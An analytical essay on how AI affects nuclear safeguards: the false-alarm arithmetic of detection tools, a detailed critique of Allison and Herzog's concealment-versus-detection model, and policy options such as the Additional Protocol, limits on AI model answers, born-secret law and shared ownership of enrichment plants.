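In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that documents describing uranium sales from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. His staff had found that they did not match genuine letters from Niger's government. AI might help forgers avoid such mistakes, but it might also help analysts spot the ones that remain.

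A convincing fake image could send inspectors after an innocent state and use up time they needed elsewhere. Once people know that good fakes exist, a guilty government can also dismiss a genuine photograph as a forgery. The agency can partly protect itself by buying images directly from satellite operators and by checking one kind of evidence against another. When a government disputes all the evidence, a site visit may be the only way to settle the question.

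### Nine false alarms for each real one

Even without forgeries, most alarms would be false, because hidden programmes are rare. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that inspectors are responsible for 180 states, which is roughly the real number with comprehensive agreements, and that one of them has a hidden enrichment programme. An AI tool reviews the evidence on every state. It flags 90 per cent of states that have a hidden programme and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that do not. On average the results would be:

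| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden programme | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| No hidden programme | 8.95 | 170.05 | 179 |
| All states | 9.85 | 170.15 | 180 |

The tool flags about ten states, and about nine of them are innocent. The chance that a flagged state has the hidden programme is 0.9 ÷ 9.85, or about 9 per cent.

Such a tool would still be useful. Before it ran, each state had a one in 180 chance of being the guilty one, so a flag raises the chance about sixteenfold, to 9 per cent. Analysts could start with ten states instead of 180, but that chance is still too low to responsibly accuse a government.

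Making the tool more sensitive would barely improve the odds that a flag is right. Even if it caught 99 per cent of hidden programmes, a flag would be right only 10 per cent of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would help much more, because a flag would then be right one time in three. Growth in honest research would raise the false-alarm rate. If the rate doubled to 10 per cent, the tool would flag about 18 innocent states, and a flag would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

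A second tool could help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were fully independent, about 64 per cent of the states that both tools flagged would have a secret programme. In practice, two tools that study the same images and trade records would often be wrong about the same states. Real tools also flag buildings, shipments or publications more often than whole countries. Very few of these many items are connected to a secret programme, so the share of flags that are false alarms could be higher than in the example.

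Euratom's camera tool largely avoids the problem because inspectors can examine all eleven events. They also know which building each camera is in and have the right to enter it.

### Why inspectors need to get inside

The inspectors in the example would gain more from visiting the ten flagged states than from an eleventh alarm. A visit gives them evidence the tool did not have, as the second tool in the calculation was supposed to do. They can compare a building with its stated purpose, question the staff and take samples. If they find nothing, they can clear an innocent government of suspicion.

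In North Korea, one visit answered the main question about the Kumchang-ni site, but analysts argued for years about Kangson, which inspectors could not enter.

Where a state has the Additional Protocol in force, the agency can follow up an alarm by first writing to the government for more detail or to resolve an inconsistency, then requesting access to the location. Most governments have an innocent explanation and can give it without much embarrassment. But only about three-quarters of states with a comprehensive agreement also have a protocol in force, according to Sevini and colleagues. If the ten flags were spread evenly across these states, two or three would be in states where the agency lacks this wider access. There could be more, since a government with something to hide has more reason than others to refuse the protocol. In a state without the protocol, the agency can still ask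 for a special inspection, but the government can refuse, as North Korea did.

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, made a similar argument about Iran in April 2026, when the United States was hoping for a new round of peace talks. He said that without inspectors in the country, the two sides would have only "an illusion of an agreement" (Euronews, 2026).

The IAEA already has warning signs in Iran. An AI tool might detect more vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, or detect them sooner, but inspectors would still have to enter the tunnels to count the uranium.

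## A model of the race between concealment and detection

AI could help a government hide an enrichment plant, and it could also help analysts find one. In a September 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog use equations to model which effect would be stronger and to estimate how many secret weapons programmes the world would fail to detect over ten years. The Society for Risk Analysis gave the article a Best Paper award, according to *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (Herzog, 2025). People looking for a figure for how much AI adds to the danger are likely to find this one, so it matters how it was derived.

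### Two scores and a gap

Allison and Herzog give each side a score. P stands for everything that helps a government build a weapon unnoticed, including AI models, 3D printing and design software. D stands for everything that helps others notice, such as satellites, sensors, inspections and data analysis. They call the difference the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where t is the number of years since 2025. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. A negative index means that detection is ahead, which they take to be the consensus view of the present.

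The two scores grow in different ways. P follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling, here 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)).

The growth rate g depends on the scenario. In "Limited AI", where AI models level off at the ability of a capable graduate student, g is 0.23, roughly the pace at which 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery spread. In "Disruptive AI" it is 0.33, which Allison and Herzog base on the growth of computing power and on the 25 months between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI" it is 1.19, based on some AI capabilities doubling every seven months in 2025.

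D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after Iraq. D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these gains to the arrival of environmental sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite images. They also model a "moonshot", a large early investment in detection that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

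### From the gap to a number

The gap determines the chance that others detect a secret attempt:

Pr(detected) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ·RAI)).

The constant κ sets how sharply the chance of detection falls as the hiders catch up. It is 0.4, or 0.6 with the moonshot. If the scores are level, the chance is 55 per cent. If the hiders are far ahead, it falls to 10 per cent but no lower, because Allison and Herzog assume there is always some chance that somebody will notice.

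They then assume that governments worldwide begin 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding up the results over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

In a variant with "opportunistic" attempts, the rate also rises as the hiders pull ahead:

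rate = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1(RAI − 40)))].

The rate can therefore reach 0.2 a year. This assumes that two or three governments that had held back might start a programme once they saw that detection had fallen well behind.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Opportunistic attempts | Moonshot and opportunistic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
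| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts in the decade means a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection can contain the danger if AI improves at a moderate pace, but not if it improves very fast. In that case, governments would have to limit the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

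### Working it by hand

Most of these results follow from the detection formula without simulation. The chance of detection is 98 per cent when the hiders are 10 points behind and 12 per cent when they are 10 points ahead. In the transformative scenario they gain those 20 points in about seven months. So others catch nearly every attempt before P overtakes D and miss nine out of ten afterwards.

That leaves the date on which the curves cross. In the limited scenario D is 55 between years 3 and 7, so P overtakes it when

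120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55,

which gives t = 6.3 years. The decade then has 3.7 years left. Multiplying by 0.05 attempts a year, and by the 0.9 that escape, gives 0.17. The same sum works for the other scenarios.

| Scenario | P overtakes D (years) | Years left in the decade | Years left × 0.05 × 0.9 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
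| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited AI, moonshot | 10.3 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI, moonshot | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI, moonshot | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The model's main output is therefore another form of the crossing date, which follows directly from the starting scores, growth rates and steps that Allison and Herzog chose. If P starts at 14 or 26 instead of 20, which changes the starting gap by 20 per cent, the limited scenario gives about 0.06 or 0.23 instead of 0.17, although they write that their results are stable under a change of that size.

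The zero for the limited scenario with a moonshot also depends on when the simulation stops. Allison and Herzog write that the crossing date goes to infinity in this case, meaning that the hiders never catch up, but P overtakes D after 10.3 years, about four months after the simulation stops, because D ends at 82 and P is still climbing towards 120. Over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, the expected number would be about 0.21. The moonshot usefully delays the crossing by four years, but it doesn't remove the danger.

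### What the scores measure

Neither score has a unit. Nobody can observe that the world's ability to hide a weapons programme stands at 20, or work out how many points Khan's stolen designs were worth to Iran. Allison and Herzog call the scores abstract and say only the gap and the growth rates matter. But the gap is also unmeasured, and the formulas depend on its size. If detection changed more gradually as the gap grew, a lead of 5 points and a lead of 30 would have very different effects.

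The growth rates have a different problem, because they come from measurements of AI capabilities. Even if some of those capabilities double every seven months, a government's ability to hide a plant may grow much more slowly, since AI has sped up calculation far more than laboratory or workshop work. The transformative scenario assumes that progress in AI carries over into concealment nearly in full until the curve approaches its ceiling. Allison and Herzog include the ceiling to allow for the limits set by material and physics, but it is more than twice the level that ordinary detection reaches, so it does little to limit concealment.

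On the other hand, AI progress since the article came out has overtaken part of the limited scenario. The tests in theoretical physics showed that models have not levelled off at the standard of a capable graduate student, at least in calculation. If g described only AI, the limited scenario would already look too cautious. But g is supposed to describe concealment, and nobody has defined how to derive that score from any test of an AI model.

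In the model, faster AI progress helps only the hiders, because D gains 5 points and then 4 whether AI improves slowly or explosively. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that AI could also improve surveillance enormously, but they expect official bodies to adopt it slowly. The long delay in updating the Additional Protocol's lists supports that expectation. However, Euratom's inspectors already use an AI tool on their camera footage, and intelligence services don't need a vote of the IAEA's Board to adopt one. The assumption that hiders would gain faster is reasonable, but the size of their advantage is a guess.

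The model also leaves out how long a programme takes. It fixes each attempt's chance of detection on the day the attempt begins. A government that started in year 5 of the limited scenario would almost certainly fail, even if it needed four years and the hiders overtook the detectors in that time. The equations therefore omit one of the main ways faster research could weaken detection, which is by giving others less time to find a programme.

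### One attempt every twenty years

Allison and Herzog defend the attempt rate of 0.05 by pointing to about ten technically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the complete fuel cycle and have not built weapons. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, the total rate is 0.05 a year. The 0.5 per cent figure is a guess.

Their other argument uses history. They count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024: Iraq's enrichment, Iran's undeclared facilities, Syria's reactor and North Korea's restarted programme. They exclude Iraq and North Korea because those efforts began before 1991, which leaves two cases in 34 years, or 0.06 a year. But Iran told the IAEA that it had received its first centrifuge blueprints in 1987, so the same rule would exclude Iran too, leaving only Syria and a rate of 0.03 a year. Libya, which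 bought centrifuges from the Khan network, is not on the list.

The exact count hardly matters, because so few cases leave the rate very uncertain. Two events in 34 years are compatible with a true rate of about 0.007 to 0.21 a year (95 per cent interval). R is proportional to the rate, so the 0.17 for limited AI could be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.7 with everything else unchanged. The list also includes only discovered efforts, so it may omit others.

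### The 90 per cent

The most important borrowed number is the chance of detection. Allison and Herzog say they set κ at 0.4 to match the IAEA's modelling standard of about 90 per cent detection, and they infer that about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment would go unnoticed. Their source is page 24 of the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which gives 90 per cent as a planning value for sampling declared material. That figure does not apply to hidden plants. The 2022 edition lists detecting them as a separate objective and gives no percentage for it.

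Specialists have tried to fill this gap. In *Expert Elicitation And The Problem Of Detecting Undeclared Activities*, Pilat, Budlong Sylvester and Stanbro (2002) of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that detection probabilities were well understood for declared sites, but that formal expert judgement was the only suitable tool for undeclared ones. They described three rounds of expert judgement between 2000 and 2002, in which experts estimated how likely the agency's analysts would be to detect each of sixteen steps on possible routes to a bomb. The experts reached consensus on nearly all the values, which the paper does not publish. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, an abstract for an IAEA symposium, Listner and Rezniczek (2014) wrote that safeguards specialists had avoided estimating these probabilities for undeclared facilities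 because they considered it impossible, and proposed four ways to attempt it.

The experts at Los Alamos expected the chance of detection to vary with how much a country could do by itself. They thought information from other governments could be decisive, although the agency could not count on it. They also doubted that the chance of detection grows over time, since a programme that has escaped notice for a while will probably go on escaping it. If so, the first section's example, with an independent one-in-five chance every year, overstates how likely a long programme is to be caught. They did not count detection as timely if it came after the state had enough material for a weapon.

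The historical record also casts doubt on the 90 per cent figure. Roberts, who has examined whether safeguards could cope with a growth in nuclear power, writes that the IAEA itself detected the violations in only one of the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, North Korea. This is a stricter test than the model's, because Allison and Herzog's D also includes detection by national intelligence services, which have found more. Four cases are too few to justify replacing 90 per cent with 25 per cent, but they make 90 per cent hard to defend as a description of the present.

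The equations do not produce 90 per cent detection at the start either. At the starting gap of −30, the formula gives a hider about one chance in 180,000 of going unnoticed. Detection falls to 90 per cent only when the detectors' lead has shrunk to about 5 points. For detection to start at 90 per cent, κ would have to be about 0.07.

Setting κ to 0.07 changes the three main results only slightly, to 0.18, 0.26 and 0.40. More attempts escape before the curves cross and fewer escape just afterwards, and these effects roughly cancel out. This agrees with Allison and Herzog's finding that κ has a minimal effect. But κ does matter for the moonshot, which reduces the limited scenario's result to about 0.05 rather than zero when κ is lower and better detectors bring the same proportional improvement. Their claim that early investment almost eliminates the danger therefore depends on assuming that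 detection is nearly perfect today.

### Errors in the article

The article contains two versions of the detection formula with opposite signs. Equation 5 is the one above. Equation 2, an earlier and simpler version without the 10 per cent floor, has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make detection almost impossible while the detectors are far ahead. It would give about 0.32, 0.22 and 0.05 for the three scenarios, and faster AI would appear to make the world safer. The published results and the proof in the appendix fit equation 5, so the minus sign looks like a misprint and not a fault in the simulation. But a formula in the appendix has the same wrong sign and would mislead a reader who rebuilt the model from it.

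A claim about the floor is more serious, because advice depends on it. Allison and Herzog rank the floor as one of the two strongest levers available to governments, and they write that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk when AI progress is explosive. In their formula, the share of attempts that escape is proportional to one minus the floor, so this change reduces the risk by about 6 per cent (0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.94). Halving the risk would take a floor of 55 per cent. In their appendix, they report that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by about a quarter, which does follow from the formula (0.95 ÷ 0.75 = 1.27). The two statements cannot both be right, and the arithmetic supports the one in the appendix.

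The other parameter is the boost from opportunistic attempts, which multiplies the basic rate by up to four. The paper states that raising the boost factor from 1 to 5 more than doubles the risk in all three scenarios. R rises linearly with this factor, so the paper's own results are enough to check the claim. It holds in the transformative scenario, where R would go from about 0.75 to 2.1, but not in the disruptive scenario, where R would go from 0.29 to 0.43, or in the limited scenario, where it would barely move.

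Some of the opportunistic results do not quite follow from the stated settings either. The formula gives about 1.34 for transformative AI and 0.42 for disruptive AI, but the article reports 1.44 and 0.36. A curve twice as steep would come close to both published figures, so the simulation may have used a different setting from the one in the text.

Allison and Herzog also describe a "strategic fork", the point beyond which better detection stops helping, and support it with a table of elasticities. According to the table's footnote, the elasticities give the change in risk when the gap moves by one point throughout the decade. But the column only compares each result with the disruptive scenario's 0.26, so it does not measure the fork. The entry for transformative AI, for example, is 0.543 because 0.403 is 54 per cent more than 0.261. The model does contain a fork, since by direct estimate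 an extra point for the detectors delays the crossing by nearly eight weeks in the limited scenario but by only about ten days in the transformative one.

None of this changes the order of the three scenarios, because a faster-growing P always overtakes the same D sooner.

### What the model can still do

Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic for organising the argument, and their interactive online version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), carries a note calling it "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". They acknowledge that governments do not decide to build weapons at random or independently of one another, and that the attempt rate leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. They also say that the point at which the chance of detection is 50% is an assumption that future research should check. They exclude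 AI systems that might pursue goals of their own. These caveats cover much of the criticism above, but they are easy to forget when results are given to two decimal places.

The model is more useful for thinking about time than about risk. The same 32-point moonshot delays the crossing by about four years if AI progress is limited, nearly three years if it is disruptive, and four months if it is transformative. This pattern does not depend on what a point represents, because whenever one side advances in fixed steps and the other speeds up, each step gains less time than the one before.

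The timing of an upgrade also matters. Allison and Herzog write that, when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. This is correct in the transformative scenario, where the first ordinary upgrade arrives in year 3, when the hiders are more than 50 points ahead. Doubling it would achieve almost nothing, while having it in year 1 would delay the crossing by about seven weeks. In the disruptive scenario, that upgrade arrives before the crossing, so having it earlier would change almost nothing, but doubling it would delay the crossing by about six months. An agency choosing between an earlier upgrade and a larger one would first have to estimate how close the crossing was, and the model cannot provide that estimate.

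The opportunistic variant quantifies the familiar worry that weaker detection would encourage more governments to attempt secret enrichment, as well as letting more attempts go undetected. In the transformative scenario, the extra attempts account for the whole rise from 0.40 to 1.44. The size of that effect depends on a multiplier that Allison and Herzog chose because it seemed plausible, without a precedent to base it on, but the mechanism is the same one that leads Narang's hedgers to start hiding.

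## Proposals for keeping verification ahead

Allison and Herzog use their model to argue for heavy early spending on detection, and for other measures in case AI advances too fast for that spending to work. Other specialists would first address the rules that give inspectors access, the information available from AI models, or the reasons governments want a bomb. All of these proposals require agreement, in some cases from the governments that inspectors worry about.

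| Proposal | What it would fix | Who has to agree | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in every state | Inspectors lack wider access in dozens of countries | Each government without one | Governments with something to hide can refuse |
| Reporting duties that name no technology | Equipment for a new method matches no list | The IAEA's Board, or each state | Vague duties are hard to enforce |
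| Early investment in detection | New tools tend to arrive after a crisis | Governments that would pay | Cost |
| Standing technical review at the IAEA | Lists and methods go out of date | The Board | Politics has blocked reviews before |
| Limits on what AI models answer | Models can supply expert advice | AI companies | States can use other models |
| Secrecy for sensitive results | Publication helps everyone at once | Lawmakers and courts | One country's law has limited reach, and inspectors may be left in the dark |
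| Fewer reasons to want a bomb | Detection may fail | The state's rivals and allies | Slow and politically costly |
| Multinational ownership of enrichment | A national plant gives its owner a head start | Countries that own plants or want them | Unequal treatment |

### The protocol in every state

Universal adoption of the Additional Protocol would help inspectors the most and require the least new drafting, because the text exists and most states already apply it. The IAEA would gain the right to follow up suspicions in the remaining states, which would also have to report research on any enrichment method while it was still in the laboratory.

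No one can force a country to accept the Additional Protocol. Iran applied it for a time and then stopped, and the IAEA could only complain. Suppliers could refuse to sell reactors to a country without a protocol, but the United States did not insist on one in its 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia. Governments also remember that the nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to work towards disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026). Its expiry makes it harder to ask other countries to accept more inspections.

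Adoption would still be worthwhile if a few countries refused. The fewer that refuse, the more each refusal stands out, and the fewer alarms would point to a country that inspectors cannot search. But the agency would have to use its new rights on a budget that is not growing.

### Duties that name no technology

Treaties tend to fix verification methods when they are signed. To prevent this, Allison and Herzog propose writing "adaptive, forward-looking clauses" into future agreements. For enrichment, such clauses could define reporting duties by purpose. A state would report the manufacture or export of equipment made for enriching uranium by any method, as well as the items already listed. The protocol's duty to describe research already works this way.

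A purpose clause would cover an unfamiliar machine without anyone having to amend a list first, but it works only if somebody knows the machine's purpose. A firm that sells lasers or precision parts may have no idea what a customer will build with them, and a customs officer can check a crate against a list but cannot see what the buyer intends to do with the contents. Honest governments could interpret the same clause differently, and a dishonest one could claim to have interpreted it narrowly. The clause would therefore work better as a supplement to the lists than as a replacement.

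It would also need to follow research across borders, which the present duty to report research does not do. This would bring many universities and cloud companies under reporting rules for the first time, and their governments would probably resist, as governments resisted the reporting of dual-use goods in 1997.

### Paying for detection before a crisis

Allison and Herzog's proposed investment programme, the Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative, would bring together governments and their intelligence services, technology companies, the IAEA and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. It would offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, pay for prototypes of new sensors, and look for ways to put promising tools into service without long bureaucratic delays. Permanent "red teams", which play the part of a government hiding a nuclear programme, would search for new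 routes to a bomb so that detection could be improved in time.

The programme addresses a problem of incentives. A handful of governments pay for verification, though every country benefits. AI companies have paying customers for each improvement, but nobody earns comparable sums from better safeguards, so detection will lag unless governments fund it.

Cost is the obvious objection, but it is hard to assess because Allison and Herzog give no budget. They write only that the cost is modest next to the losses it would avert. That would be true of almost any plausible sum if a hidden weapons programme led to a war, but finance ministries rarely fund safeguards on that basis. A cheaper start would be to use the support programmes through which individual governments already fund development work for the IAEA. Allison and Herzog suggest that the agency request particular detection tools through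 these programmes and that groups of willing states try them out first. Neither step would need a vote of the Board. The volunteers might well be the agency's usual donors, though, and a government under suspicion could then call the tools instruments of its rivals.

They also want verification bodies to work "more like startups than bureaucracies". That suits tools that suggest where to look, since a wrong suggestion only wastes some of an analyst's time, but not evidence that the agency puts before its Board, where one serious error could discredit later findings. It may be best to adopt the search tools quickly and take longer to test any tool used to produce evidence.

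The red teams' findings would be dangerous because they would show governments how to escape detection. They would therefore have to be secret, which would limit how many of the agency's member states could judge whether the money was well spent.

Even at its best, the programme only gains time, and in Allison and Herzog's own model it gains very little if AI progress is explosive.

### A review that nobody has to request

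A standing technical review on a fixed calendar would address the reluctance that has left the protocol's lists unchanged since 1997, because neither member states nor IAEA staff would have to start the process. Allison and Herzog suggest that the agency regularly examine whether to use new techniques in its work under the protocol. They also favour standing technical bodies with the power to revise verification measures as technology changes.

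A body with the power to make binding decisions could impose new duties on a state that had voted against them, and few parliaments seem likely to agree to that in advance. The Board already has a similar power over the lists and has never used it. An advisory body would be much easier to create, but governments could ignore its advice, just as most of them sent no reports under the agency's voluntary export scheme.

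Laser enrichment would be a good first subject for such a review, since the agency has little experience with it and a commercial plant may be operating by 2030. A review that could not prepare inspectors for a method companies have been announcing for years would be unlikely to prepare them for an unexpected one.

### What AI models will answer

Some proposals aim to slow governments that are trying to hide enrichment. The simplest is for AI companies to stop their models from helping with weapons work, as several already try to do. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offers the classifier the company built with the American nuclear weapons agency as a "blueprint" for other developers. If more developers adopted it, a government whose scientists were refused by one commercial model could not simply turn to another. But companies cannot refuse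 every question about enrichment, because reactor operators, regulators and safeguards inspectors also ask such questions.

Government review of new models could add a second check, but knowledge of enrichment does not appear to trigger a review under the framework the US administration presented to AI companies in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, the framework asks developers to submit closed American models for testing before release if they show the most advanced hacking abilities. The process is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026).

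Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework also exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xinhua's sources said that officials might review such models later if their abilities jumped. For nuclear purposes, the review should come before release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can add filters to a closed model at any time or cut off a suspicious customer.

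Allison and Herzog propose extending export controls to open-weight models that users could adapt for weapons work. They would use the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. China is not a member, and Chinese companies made both of the downloadable models in the physics tests described earlier. The controls would mainly restrict developers in member countries.

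Those tests suggest that limits on the best commercial models have some value, because the downloadable models did much worse. A government that cannot use the best models for secret work has to wait for the downloadable ones to catch up. The wait may be short, but even a short delay matters in a race measured in months and years.

Company rules and export controls would not cover a model that a government had trained for itself. Governments with nuclear weapons are the furthest along in developing such models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes how the United States is pushing its national laboratories, which remain central to its nuclear deterrent, to work with the leading AI companies. It warns that these partnerships give attackers more ways to gain access. A theft from such a project could reveal more than any chatbot would, so good security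 at the laboratories also helps prevent proliferation.

### Withholding results

In February 1940, before governments tried secrecy, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who feared a German bomb, held back a paper, and colleagues did the same. According to a history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by two researchers at AI safety organisations, the most important of the withheld papers reported a measurement on a possible reactor material. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and ignored the material for the rest of the war.

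That success depended on how few people could do the work, which left the Germans with nobody to correct their mistake. If many laboratories can ask an AI system to repeat a calculation, withholding one paper will delay others less than it did in 1940. It may still cause some delay, particularly where the result comes from an experiment that others would have to build. The AI companies that restricted access to their cryptography findings in late 2026 were betting on a similar delay.

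American law goes further than voluntary restraint, as the SILEX case showed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers information on weapon design and on the production of "special nuclear material", which includes enriched uranium. Such information is classified from the moment it exists, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. The head of the Energy Department's classification office told Secrecy News that the department had classified at least one other private laser technology besides SILEX.

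### Can an AI's answer be born secret?

*AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis by Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that the born-secret doctrine can very probably cover the output of an AI model. The doctrine applies regardless of who produced the information or how, so it would cover a discovery by a student working alone.

Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had put the article together from interviews and public sources. Government lawyers conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in connecting ideas that nobody had connected in print. The judge, with misgivings, granted a preliminary injunction. The same argument would apply well to language models, which connect published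 ideas all the time. However, the case is a weak precedent because the government dropped it later that year, after a newspaper had published similar material, and no higher court ever ruled on the doctrine.

To convict somebody, prosecutors would also have to show intent to harm the United States, or reason to believe that the information would be used to harm it. Zhang and Henderson think the second test might be easy to meet. In the *Progressive* case, the judge largely assumed the publisher's knowledge once he had decided that the article was dangerous. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might soon assist with nuclear weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings against them. Unfortunately, a company might therefore be legally safer if it never checked whether its models could assist.

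The law would treat open and closed models differently. If a company can filter what its model tells users, perhaps only particular answers would count as secret. But if users can extract the information from released weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), the weights themselves might be secret from the moment of training. Releasing them could then be a crime, and nobody could undo the release.

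Zhang and Henderson's examples concern weapon design, and enrichment is a harder case. The government has declassified a good deal of nuclear information, partly to promote civilian power, so an accurate answer about an established enrichment method may be legal. A new method developed by an AI system might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, and the engineers running the system might not recognise it as such. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance, and to evaluate both open models and systems that can do scientific research on their own. Informal contacts with the government may be enough for a few large companies but not for the smaller developers that will reach the same level later.

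The Constitution limits what research the government can classify, but the courts have not settled where that limit lies. Mark and Scher studied a related proposal, to classify research on AI itself, and concluded that it would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher also found that no existing law would permit the classification, so Congress would have to pass one, and that a single routine step in writing the rules, getting approval to collect information from companies, can take more than 200 days. Under current law, then, the government could claim an AI system's results on enrichment as classified, but not the research that made the system able to produce them.

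Secrecy also hinders verification. Under the 1954 Act, there shall be "no exchange of Restricted Data with other nations", with authorised exceptions, until effective international safeguards exist. An American discovery of a new enrichment method would fall under that rule, but the IAEA's inspectors, who come from many countries, would need to know something about the method to look for it. This has already happened on a small scale with SILEX, where secrecy kept inspectors from learning about laser plants. The Act allows officials to declassify information, and Mark and Scher list verifying arms control treaties among the purposes of declassification. Officials could use that power to tell the IAEA what a new kind of plant would look like without explaining how it worked.

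Zhang and Henderson end by doubting their own proposal. They write that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus less on information and more on later steps. For enrichment, those steps are obtaining the uranium, building the plant and running it, all of which inspectors and intelligence services already try to monitor.

### Fewer reasons to want a bomb

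Detection, export controls and secrecy are all meant to make a bomb harder to get. Another approach is to reduce the number of governments that want one. American nuclear specialists have been divided between these approaches since 1945, according to Jenkins. Kemp favours the second because he thinks the technical barriers have already fallen, and in 2014 he called for a return to institutions that focus on motives.

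The sketch in the first section shows why this approach does not depend on the size of a plant. A government that fears exposure half as much as it wants a weapon will enrich in secret as long as its chance of being caught is below two-thirds, so it would accept a three-year project with a 49 per cent chance of detection. If a peace settlement or an alliance made the weapon worth 60 per cent less to it, the threshold would fall to 44 per cent and it would not start the project, even with no improvement in detection. A government that saw no value in a weapon would not build a secret plant even if it were impossible to detect.

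Specialists disagree about which motives matter. Scheinman (2021), a former American nonproliferation envoy, thinks security best explains the few known cases. Pakistan and Israel had fought wars with their neighbours, India wanted to counterbalance China, and North Korea presumably wanted protection from attack or coercion. On this view, the remedy would be to reduce the threat or protect the state from it. Allison and Herzog also recommend security assurances tailored to particular countries. Wilson (2018), in *Strengthening Nonproliferation*, puts more weight on prestige. He argues that governments have done almost nothing to reduce the appeal of nuclear weapons as symbols of national power, and that some security measures may increase it.

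These remedies can work against each other. An American guarantee reassures an ally partly because American nuclear weapons stand behind it, so each new guarantee shows how useful the weapons are. Kemp wants both. He told MIT News that governments should try to make leaders who seek the bomb objects of contempt, as the world had done with chemical weapons, and that this would require seriously examining how useful America's own arsenal is. The chemical precedent is mixed, since the Assad government used chemical weapons in 2013 and stayed in power for another eleven years.

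Kemp also wrote that persuasion would be hardest with isolated states like North Korea, states that regard a superpower as an enemy, like Iran, and states that fear for their existence. These governments are the most likely to build a secret plant. He worried in 2014 that events in Ukraine and the Arab uprisings would lead some governments to reconsider the value of a bomb. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 may have given them a stronger reason to do so, since Iran had no nuclear weapon to deter the attacks.

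Outside pressure may also be weakening. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected sanctions to lose force as countries found ways around them, and rivalry among the United States, Russia and China to hinder joint action. In the sketch, weaker pressure lowers the penalty for being caught, so deterring a government takes a higher chance of detection. Security settlements take years and can collapse with a change of leader, but they are the only measures here that would still work if detection failed.

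### Shared ownership of enrichment plants

A middle course would let countries keep nuclear power but end purely national control of enrichment. The idea dates to 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived a version of it by suggesting that countries restrict enrichment to plants under multinational control. Several governments would own and staff each plant, so none could use it to make weapon material without its partners noticing.

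Shared ownership would also help detect hidden plants, though only indirectly. A country can now explain away suspicious research or purchases as part of its legal fuel programme. If no country enriched uranium alone, any sign of national enrichment would indicate a violation, and analysts would no longer have to guess the owner's intent. Hedging within a legal programme would become much harder.

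Urenco, the European centrifuge consortium, is the best-known working example. It kept its members honest with one another, but Khan got access to its designs through his job at a Dutch subcontractor and took them home to Pakistan. Any new consortium would need strict rules on who could see the technology, but partners who paid for a plant without being allowed to understand it might feel like customers.

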